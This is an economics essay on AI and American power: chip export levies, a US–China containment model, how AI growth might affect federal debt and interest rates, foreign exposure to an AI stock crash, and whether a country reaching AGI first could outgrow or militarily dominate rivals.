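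Washington also offers its partners incentives. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first signatories, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Members hope for investment and easier access to American technology, but the declaration does not guarantee them chips. The November rule put Singapore on the list of five less than a year after it joined.

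### A levy on sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. This was a literal hegemon tax, a term usually used figuratively. The arrangement was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In January 2026 the government got around the problem by taxing the chips as imports. The export rule requires an American laboratory to test them before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan first enter the United States. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes a 25% duty, from 15 January, on certain advanced chips that are not for use in the country. The National Law Review warned companies that the duty could apply to H200s on their way to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section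 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that they cannot do so here.

If the duty applied to the full $2.4 billion of third-quarter sales, it raised $600 million. On the $317 billion estimate, that is less than 1% of what the United States gains from the dollar's role in a quarter. Chinese buyers bear the cost if Nvidia can raise its price by the full amount of the duty. Otherwise, Nvidia's shareholders bear part of it. The duty has raised nothing from Nvidia's sales to China since the company stopped shipping there. The more of a rival's purchases a government prevents, the less money it can earn from them.

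### When containing a rival pays

*The Great Game*, by Clayton and colleagues, models competition between the United States and China. In the model, each country makes an input, such as chips, and a finished product, such as AI services, and each needs some of the other's input. Allies buy from only one of the two, while countries in between buy AI from both.

The hegemons first set levies on the inputs they sell each other. Each then threatens to cut other countries off from its finished product unless they pay, make concessions or change what they buy from the rival. As with financial services, a hegemon can demand at most what a country in between would lose without its product. Leaving out economies of scale, such a country's profit is

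*profit = a·x + b·y − ½x² − ½y² − K·x·y*,

where *x* and *y* are the amounts of American and Chinese AI it buys, *a* and *b* are what the first unit of each is worth to it above the price, and *K* measures how far one can replace the other. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 10, and the United States then puts a levy on chips that makes each unit of Chinese AI dearer by 2:

| | AI with separate uses (*K* = 0) | Partial substitutes (*K* = 0.5) |
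|---|---|---|
| Country's profit with both kinds of AI | 100 | 66.7 |
| Profit with Chinese AI only | 50 | 50 |
| Most the United States can demand | 50 | 16.7 |
| Most it can demand after the levy | 50 | 24 |
| Fall in Chinese AI sales to the country | 20% | 40% |

When American and Chinese AI have separate uses, the levy adds nothing to American power, so the United States should charge only what brings in the most money and keep selling chips. When they are substitutes, the levy raises what the United States can demand from this country by 7.3, because it makes the Chinese alternative worse. But Chinese AI companies then sell less and buy fewer American chips. Containment is worthwhile if the extra power over all such countries is worth more than the lost chip profits.

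Containment works better for the United States when other countries profit a lot from American AI. If they hardly need it, a threat to withdraw it is weak, and the United States does better to earn what it can from chips. Economies of scale strengthen the case for containment, because Chinese AI becomes more expensive for everyone when fewer countries buy it. Based on the model, containment seems the better policy for chatbots and coding tools, where Chinese products are close substitutes. The case is less clear for industrial robots, since American developers concentrate more on software.

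The direct cost in lost trade is now small. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, and the company assumes no further revenue from AI chips there in its forecasts. China had supplied about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, so earlier restrictions had already caused most of the loss.

The loss of influence could be larger. In the basic model China cannot replace American chips, but Clayton and colleagues discuss an extension in which China invests in its own chips when the levy is high. Xiang argues that something similar will happen with software. As more developers adapt their programs to Chinese hardware, Nvidia will face tougher competition in China even if Washington later relaxes its rules. Containment would then have ended the Chinese dependence on American technology that made it possible. It matters a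 great deal whether this takes three years or fifteen, but the model has no timescale.

Countries between rival hegemons can gain from the rivalry, because each hegemon wants its own product to be attractive and their opposing demands partly cancel out. Allies are in a weaker position because they have only one supplier. Clayton and colleagues conjecture that a hegemon with a rising rival may start to extract more, even from its allies, because it expects to lose its advantages anyway and so has less reason to show restraint.

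### Who writes the rules for AI?

The United States sets conditions for how other countries use American chips but accepts few international rules for its own AI. In February 2025 it declined to sign a mild declaration that about sixty countries had endorsed at a summit in Paris. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

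The European Union's AI Act is the strongest foreign law affecting American AI companies. It applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, and developers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the law is under pressure from American officials and from European companies that find it burdensome. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. European industry wanted the delay anyway, so the threat probably explains only part of it.

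Talks with China have produced less. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump spoke of shared guardrails without saying what they were. According to Voice of America, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. On 17 November China's commerce ministry complained that the new chip rule, which took effect two days later, departed from "the important consensus" between the two presidents.

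Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would set out principles on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States could decline to join, or could sign and interpret the principles freely.

None of these efforts legally binds the US government. EU law is the only one with much practical force, because it binds American companies, which may change a product worldwide to meet European requirements. Washington can still bargain over enforcement, as it did over the minimum tax.

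China's hold on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, has constrained Washington more than any of these rules. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on their export. Within weeks it had suspended them for a year, and the United States had suspended a rule extending its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Clayton and colleagues also sketch this kind of bargaining. In their account, the threats determine how the two hegemons divide the gains, and neither has to carry them out. Once they settle, they seek the largest joint gain, as a single hegemon would. A third country that refuses one of them can still buy from the other, unless the two also agree to cut it off together.

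## The AI investment boom and American debt

The chip trade sends foreign savings mostly into American shares, so it does little for the US Treasury, which had to borrow about $2 trillion in the year to September 2026. AI could help the Treasury more by speeding up economic growth. Reason's *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI and robotics are "the only thing that can solve for the debt situation". Most estimates suggest AI would slow the rise in American debt without stopping it. How much it helps depends on how far interest rates rise and whether Congress spends the extra tax revenue.

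### What the government owes

The deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, up 12% and the highest since 2021, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Budget Deficit Hits $1.99 Trillion In FY26, Highest Since 2021*. Customs duty refunds of $145 billion account for about two-thirds of the increase and should not recur, but interest payments will. Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, puts net interest at $1.05 trillion. That is nearly a fifth of revenue, which rose by only 3%, to $5.4 trillion.

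US federal debt is $40.3 trillion, but the government owes about $8 trillion of that to itself. Outside lenders held $31.7 trillion at the end of June, $2.7 trillion more than a year earlier, according to the American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report June 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects this debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Britain owed about as much relative to its GDP after the Napoleonic wars and took a century to pay it down, even though it was the world's leading industrial power.

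### Growth against interest

Without its interest payments, the government would have had a deficit of about $0.94 trillion, or 3% of GDP. Economists call this the primary deficit. The debt ratio then changes each year roughly as follows:

*next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r − g) + primary deficit*

Suppose debt starts at 100% of GDP, the primary deficit stays at 3%, and *r* and *g* are equal at first. AI then raises growth by two points:

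| What happens to interest rates | *r − g* | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No AI boom, for comparison | 0 | 130 |
| Rates do not change | −2 points | 109 |
| Rates rise by one point | −1 point | 119 |
| Rates rise by two points at once | 0 | 130 |
| The average rate rises by 0.2 points a year | −1.8 points, rising to 0 | 121 |

When *r − g* is zero, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by the primary deficit alone, three points a year. When *r − g* is minus two points, the existing debt shrinks by 2% a year relative to GDP, which at first offsets two-thirds of the new borrowing. The ratio still rises towards 150%, the level at which 2% of the debt equals the primary deficit.

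If interest rates rise as much as growth, the gain disappears, though this may take some years, as the last row shows. The Treasury pays the higher rate only on new bonds, including those that replace maturing ones, so the average rate on the debt rises slowly. By the tenth year, the debt is nine points of GDP lower than it would have been without this delay, but after that growth no longer reduces the debt ratio.

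The example keeps the primary deficit fixed. In practice, a richer economy generates more tax revenue, and if spending rises more slowly than revenue, the primary deficit shrinks. The official estimates depend heavily on this second effect.

### Estimates of the gain

The smallest estimates treat AI as a useful but ordinary technology. CBO's current forecast assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, so its projection of debt rising to 175% of GDP already includes some help from AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make GDP 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, almost 3% larger in 2055 and 3.7% larger in 2075. About half of the 2055 gain comes by 2035, so growth speeds up for a while and then slows again.

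Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* combines the assumptions of CBO and Penn Wharton and estimates that AI would lower federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035, less than a quarter of the 2026 deficit. These assumptions look cautious now, because AI has improved a great deal since Penn Wharton published its figures in September 2025. Penn Wharton's director, Kent Smetters, had already told the Concord Coalition that about 40% of the economy was exposed to AI, and that up to three-quarters of the work in occupations such as office administration was replaceable (*The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

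More optimistic assumptions about growth still leave a large deficit. Yale's Budget Lab modelled a boom in which GDP grows by 3.3% a year and workers receive a smaller share of it. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that this would raise federal revenue in 2030 by $216 billion, but CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, give the largest estimate. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but they think effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of that reduction. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports some of their figures for 2036. Better medicine could add three million people of retirement age, and six million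 fewer people might be working. An AI arms race could add over $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. Higher interest rates could cost about $60 billion.

The $60 billion estimate for added interest looks low. Even with much smaller deficits, the debt would be at least $45 trillion by 2036, so $60 billion a year corresponds to an increase of little more than a tenth of a percentage point in the average interest rate. An increase of a full point would cost at least $450 billion a year.

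An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues, contrary to the optimists, that AI will cost the government more than it adds in tax revenue. In the article's model, productivity rises quickly in most of the economy but not in health care. Hospitals have to compete for workers whose wages are rising elsewhere, so care becomes more expensive, and the government pays for much of it. Higher interest rates add to the government's costs. However, the result depends on AI doing little for health care, which is hard to defend when AI can already do much of the paperwork.

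### Most of the saving depends on Congress

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out the most transparent calculation. It applies CBO's methods to four scenarios that go beyond the AI growth already in CBO's forecast. Elmendorf is a former CBO director.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
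|---|---|---|---|
| None (CBO's forecast) | None | – | 175 |
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 |
| 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126 |
| 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

In the scenario where everyone gains, GDP is 5% higher than forecast after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. Debt is 39 percentage points lower as a share of GDP, which offsets about half of the rise that CBO expects. Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only two from higher revenue relative to GDP. The remaining seven are the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on the existing debt.

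Spending lags partly because of how the law works. Starting Social Security pensions rise with productivity because they depend on past wages, but after retirement a worker's pension rises only with prices. Spending that Congress approves each year, such as on defence and roads, falls from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5% by 2056 in this scenario, because CBO assumes it grows with inflation for the first ten years.

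Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and the other spending that Congress approves each year has shown none for six. Roads and schools need bigger budgets to keep pace with a richer society. If Congress kept spending at its forecast share of GDP, only about nine of the 39 points would remain.

The interest rate assumption matters less here. Dynan and colleagues follow CBO in assuming that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth, but if rates did not change, debt would be another 12 points lower.

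In the model by Jiang and colleagues, the government's interest rate rises by 0.87 percentage points if foreigners lose their special demand for dollar bonds. On CBO's debt path, that increase would add very roughly 35 to 40 percent of GDP to the debt over thirty years. Half a point of extra productivity growth could just about offset the effect of losing the reserve role, but it could not also stop the debt from rising.

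Other countries would also benefit from AI. The OECD, working with Reuters, estimates that AI could hold its members' debt to about 140% of GDP in 2036, instead of 150%, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Could Ease Debt Pressures, But Won’t Solve Fiscal Crises* (2026). If Chen and colleagues are right that a leading borrower's position depends on its *relative* fiscal strength, growth shared by every rich country does little to protect the American position. To protect it, the United States would need its companies to collect an unusually large share of the gains, and would need to be able to tax them.

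### When wages become profits

That second condition is a problem, because the US government taxes work more heavily than capital. The top rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold a lot of capital and pay even less.

Dynan and colleagues estimate how lightly the government would tax the new income if it all went to capital. They reason as follows:

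1. An ordinary new investment, which earns just enough to be worth making, faces a tax rate of about 10%. The rate is about 6% on equipment and 21% on buildings.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%. A company first pays 21% on its profit, and shareholders then pay about 9% on what remains.
3. If half of AI's capital income is of each kind, the average is 19%. Tax evasion lowers it to about 15%.

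The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax. If the income from AI went to both workers and owners in that group and was taxed at that rate, one point of extra productivity growth would cut the debt to 81% of GDP in 2056, below today's level. If all of that income went to capital, the debt would be 126% of GDP. The tax code therefore makes a difference of 45 points, more than the gain in the scenario where everyone benefits.

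These rates are rough guesses, especially the equal split between ordinary and unusually high profits. If a few AI companies earn most of the profits, more of those profits will be taxed at 28%. But the Yale model gives a similar result, with a revenue gain in 2030 that is roughly half as large if more income goes to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* However, debt falls by more when the gains go to the wages and capital of the richest fifth than when everyone benefits, because the rich pay higher income tax rates.

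Supporting displaced workers would be another cost. In the scenario with the most job losses, about 6% of a labour force of 170 million, or 10 million people, lose work for good. In most states, unemployment benefits replace about half of a worker's former pay, up to a limit, and stop after 26 weeks. A programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade offered training and paid older workers half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but it has been closed to people laid off since mid-2022.

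The debt figures in the table do not include new help for these people. If Congress gave each of the 10 million $30,000 a year, it would cost $300 billion a year, about 1% of today's GDP. If spending rose steadily to that level over thirty years, it would add about 15 points to the debt ratio and cancel almost a third of the improvement in that scenario.

Congress could tax capital more. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested ending the lower tax rate on capital gains. A higher tax on corporate profits would also reach foreigners, who own about 30% of American shares. If shareholders bore all of it, an extra $100 billion a year in corporate tax would take about $30 billion from foreigners. This would be a form of hegemon tax, and it would raise more than twice as much as Miran's fee on foreign bondholders. But it could make American shares less attractive to the savers financing the boom.

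### Would AI raise interest rates?

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise as soon as people expect AI to transform the economy. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save today. So does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer more. In a textbook version,

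*r = ρ + γ·g + δ*,

where *ρ* is impatience, *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction.

This is bad for the Treasury. If *γ* is 1, faster growth raises the interest rate by the same amount and *r − g* does not change. Many economists use higher values. If *γ* is 2, two percentage points of extra growth raise the rate by four. Debt in the earlier example would then reach about 155% of GDP after ten years once all of it carried the new rate, which is higher than without AI. A risk of extinction would raise interest costs without adding any growth. Rates could also rise when investors start to expect the boom, years before it brings in any tax revenue.

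Chow and his co-authors support the theory with data from many countries showing that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. An earlier forum version, *AGI and the EMH*, takes its title from the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know. It doubted short timelines because real rates were low, so investors seemed to reject the idea of transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply and bet against the market.

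*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for this effect in bond yields around the release of new AI models and finds the opposite, with long-term yields falling and staying lower for weeks. According to MIT Sloan, the sample covered 15 release dates from five leading laboratories. Together, the changes left Treasury yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, from an average of around 4.25%. If the theory is right, investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth in consumption, or by judging both utopia and extinction less likely.

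A cumulative effect that large is hard to believe. The method compares yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Fifteen such periods contain 465 trading days, and 2023 and 2024 had only about 500. Almost any news about inflation or the Federal Reserve in those two years would therefore fall close to a release. Andrews and Farboodi assume that release dates are unrelated to such news, which may be true on average, but 15 dates is a small sample.

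*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the exercise with 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields again fell by about 10 basis points around the typical release of a closed model, which only its developer can run, but rose by about 10 around releases of open-weight models. The effect across all models was close to zero. Whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

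Björkegren suggests, among other explanations, that investors may think open models spread the gains more widely, or that many firms will borrow to build their own systems. If either explanation is right, the spread of the technology would raise American borrowing costs, while a lead kept by a few companies would lower them. But he warns that the sample is small and that the release dates may coincide with other market movements. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect AI to lower interest rates, and it does not show that AI has raised them.

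The investment itself puts more direct pressure on interest rates. Ma reports that the largest technology companies will probably spend over $1 trillion in 2027, about half the federal deficit. Companies building data centres will be competing with the Treasury for the same savings. Dynan and colleagues note that AI could also attract foreign capital and so hold rates down. That would help the Treasury most if foreigners bought bonds, but lately they have preferred shares.

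### Arithmetic and politics

In their 2025 interview, Patel asked Rogoff to imagine that AI could do every computer-based job within twenty years. Rogoff answered that a productivity boost of that size could solve fiscal problems if it came quickly. But he pointed out that many countries got into trouble even when their growth rates were higher than their interest rates. "Nobody ever defaulted or had high inflation because of arithmetic," he said. He blamed political pressure over who should pay.

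He also thought that AGI on this scale would make today's populism "seem like nothing". Millions of people who lost their jobs would still vote, and politicians would find it easier to borrow to support them than to tax the owners of AI. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that spending will shrink relative to GDP for thirty years while the labour market is in upheaval.

Rogoff expects real interest rates to rise, partly because AI needs so much energy and makes capital more valuable, and also because debts are growing and countries are rearming. He told the Hoover Institution that in the years after the 2008 crisis he had argued with economists such as Lawrence Summers and Olivier Blanchard, who thought very low real rates were permanent, which made government debt seem costless. He has been right so far, as the real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds averaged about zero between 2012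 and 2021 and has been higher since.

Rogoff thinks it more likely than not that the United States will have a burst of inflation within a decade because of its debt. Only about 10% of federal debt is indexed to inflation, so an unexpected 10% rise in prices would cut the real value of the rest by about $2.6 trillion. Foreigners would bear about $800 billion of that loss. This would be the hegemon tax in its crudest form, and lenders would probably demand higher rates afterwards. Rogoff's forecast is a judgement about American politics, which nobody can calculate, but the Dutch and British governments both eventually left their lenders with large real losses.

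### From bonds to shares

For most of the past half-century, the typical foreign holder of American assets was a central bank that wanted safety, but now it is more likely to be a pension fund or household that wants to own part of the technology industry. In mid-2024, foreigners held about $17 trillion of American shares, roughly twice their holdings of Treasury bonds. They are still buying more than twice as much in shares as in Treasuries.

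The shift toward shares changes what the United States gains from foreign savings. Shares bring in no seigniorage, because their buyers expect to earn more than they would on bonds. If the AI boom succeeds, foreign shareholders will collect close to a third of the profits that American listed companies make from it. Foreign demand does let those companies raise capital more cheaply, but this benefit comes from investors' hopes for the companies and would disappear if those hopes faded.

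Even Rogoff is unsure whether those hopes are excessive. He told Patel that he expected foreign shares to do better than American ones, since no market outperforms forever and Europe has room to catch up. But he added that this might not hold, given all the AI in the United States.

### Who would lose in a crash?

Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026 on renewed fears about the AI boom. A full crash would cost investors far more than the dot-com crash did. Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and the IMF's former second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that if American shares fell as much as they did after the dot-com boom, American households would lose more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's GDP. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, or about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP, compared with around $2 trillion in the dot-com crash.

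The figures measure a fall from the 2025 market value, so they include profits that investors had made only on paper. They illustrate a crash rather than forecast one, since Gopinath did not say how likely it was. Such a crash would not mean that AI had failed. The internet kept spreading after 2000 even though most of the companies that had promised to profit from it disappeared.

An AI crash would divide losses very differently from the 2008 crisis, when wealth moved from Americans to foreigners. On Gopinath's figures, foreigners would bear about 40% of the combined loss. They in effect now insure the American technology boom, which reduces one of the leading power's traditional burdens.

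A foreign saver's loss would also depend on the dollar's exchange rate. Suppose a Korean household owns $100,000 of American shares and they fall by 40%. If the dollar rises by 10% against the won, as it often has in a crisis, the household loses 34% in won. If the dollar falls by 10%, as it did against several currencies in 2025, the household loses 46%.

A crash today would force the US government to borrow more. Capital gains taxes were the main reason revenue rose so fast in the 1990s, and the improvement in the budget was gone within a decade, as Bove notes. A crash would again reduce revenue from those taxes, just as spending on the unemployed rose.

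The cost of that extra borrowing would depend on where frightened investors put their money. After the dot-com crash and in 2008, they bought Treasury bonds, and the government's interest rate fell when it needed to borrow most. In April 2025, they sold shares, bonds and dollars at the same time. That sell-off lasted only a few weeks and had a clear political cause, so investors might still buy Treasuries if AI shares crashed. If they did not, the government would have to refinance several trillion dollars of maturing debt at higher rates while its revenue was falling.

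## If one country reaches AGI first

If AGI raised growth in every rich country at once, it would do little for America's standing as a borrower. The United States would gain much more if it reached AGI first and stayed ahead. Its lead in AI models has usually been less than a year, which is short compared with Britain's century-long lead in industry or even America's four-year monopoly on atomic weapons. Some writers still think a lead of a few months could be enough, because AGI would speed up all later progress.

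### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities. American companies have built every leading model on that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Opinions about the gap between American and Chinese AI varied widely during 2026. In April the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of web page coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and found them significantly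 below those of the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But in October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the overall gap at about 3%, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

By December the gap had widened again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with four points in January. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index that gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complicated tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

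钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* attributes the renewed US lead in large models to China's shortage of compute and tighter limits on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be a setback, but Epoch has recorded longer gaps since 2023. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that China also has dozens of capable developers, while the United States has three leading ones. The failure of one Chinese company would therefore change little.

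### The same delay at a faster pace

AI now does a growing part of AI research. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%. OpenAI's researchers each run AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day, up from half a day. These figures don't measure how much faster AI makes the companies. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

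The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a given delay produces. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a country seven months behind trails by about eight points. If the leader's pace doubled and the delay stayed the same, the country would trail by 16. Something like this may already have begun in early 2026. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were then only four months behind closed ones but still trailed by eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

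### How one country could outgrow the others

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that AGI could make a country's growth rate rise as its economy gets bigger. Until now, if two countries both doubled their output every 30 years, the larger one stayed the same number of times larger. With AGI, a country could spend its output on chips and robots that do more work, which would produce more output to spend.

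In the simplest version, the growth rate equals a constant *k* times output. Starting from *Y₀*, output after *t* years is then

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)*.

Suppose *k* is 0.001 and the two countries start at 25 and 17, roughly the American and Chinese percentages of world output:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Rival's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
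| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 17 | 1.7% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 5% | 26 | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 35 | 3.5% | 2.9 |
| 35 | 200 | 20% | 42 | 4.2% | 4.8 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 100% | 50 | 5% | 20 |

Nearly all of the divergence between the leader and other countries comes at the end of the period. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 40, so the formula must stop holding before then, as growth meets physical limits. Davidson thinks those limits are far away and that output could eventually double within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

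The formula also favours whichever economy is larger at the start, which depends on how size is measured. After adjusting for prices, China's economy is already about 30% larger than America's, so under the same formula China would pull away. The argument therefore holds only if the leader in AI speeds up first and builds a clear lead in output before others follow.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

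A trading country's growth depends on its partners, so the size of its trading bloc matters more than its own size. If the United States had 25% of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country must start with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks AGI could raise the United States above half of world output. He says Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That figure follows if American output grows eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3. But eightfold looks too high, because the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share only tripled between 1700 and 1870, from about 3% to 9%. If American output tripled relative to the rest of the world's,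 the United States would produce about half of world output. America and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc is a more plausible winner than one country.

Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on foreign suppliers. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and no country could quickly replace every such supplier. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or cut its trade ties gradually.

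This answer assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs. Each side is left with 20% of the original world output, so the leader no longer has a majority. China's controls on rare earths in 2025 showed that a supplier of cheap materials can do a lot of damage to a much more advanced customer.

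### Could the leader keep its technology at home?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, and they can take robots and chips apart to learn how they work.

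If the United States leads, its companies would also want to sell abroad. AGI supplies cheap thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. An American AI could show German workers how to use German machines to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. The German firm might keep most of the gain if several American companies compete for the contract, but a single American supplier could charge a monopoly price and take most of it.

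To stop this, Washington would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable exports. Davidson expects such an effort only if a small group seizes power, or if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

AGI could plausibly make secrecy easier for the leading country. Once AIs did the research inside a data centre, few people would know anything worth stealing, and human spies could not get hired to do the work. If progress ran at 100 times its normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Leaks and espionage would still move at human speed, so anything a rival copied would be obsolete by the time it was built.

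This argument is convincing if the follower has only human engineers. A follower with its own good AI, or with access to the leader's, could also copy much faster. The speed of diffusion therefore depends largely on whether the leader sells its best models, which is a commercial and political decision. The hundredfold pace is also far beyond anything measured so far. If the pace of progress doubles, as METR estimates, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the earlier pace. That would help the leader sell software but would hardly be enough to dominate the world.

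### Would allies go along?

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who sees this coming might refuse to join the first bloc.

A shared ideology or a binding promise might hold the bloc together, but a single country has a government that can prevent a split. A split is therefore a bigger problem for an alliance than for the United States alone, even though an alliance is more likely to have the necessary output. Canada and the European countries would have to trust Washington not to leave them behind later, and its recent use of tariffs and chip licences against its partners makes that promise harder to believe.

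The leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might use its lead to take most of the energy in the solar system. It would then stay ahead even after others had caught up in technology, though this would happen long after the Treasury's interest payments had stopped being a concern.

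### A military lead and the threat of sabotage

Economic growth is a slower route to a decisive strategic advantage than military technology. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the first country with superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army with few losses. If AI compresses decades of weapons research into a year or two, a short lead could be just as decisive. Superintelligence might even let the leading country find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a reliable missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer deterred it.

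The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises his argument as being that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The United States won few concessions with its atomic monopoly, which gives Fearon some support. If he is right, the country leading in AI could be much richer than China and still be unable to disarm it.

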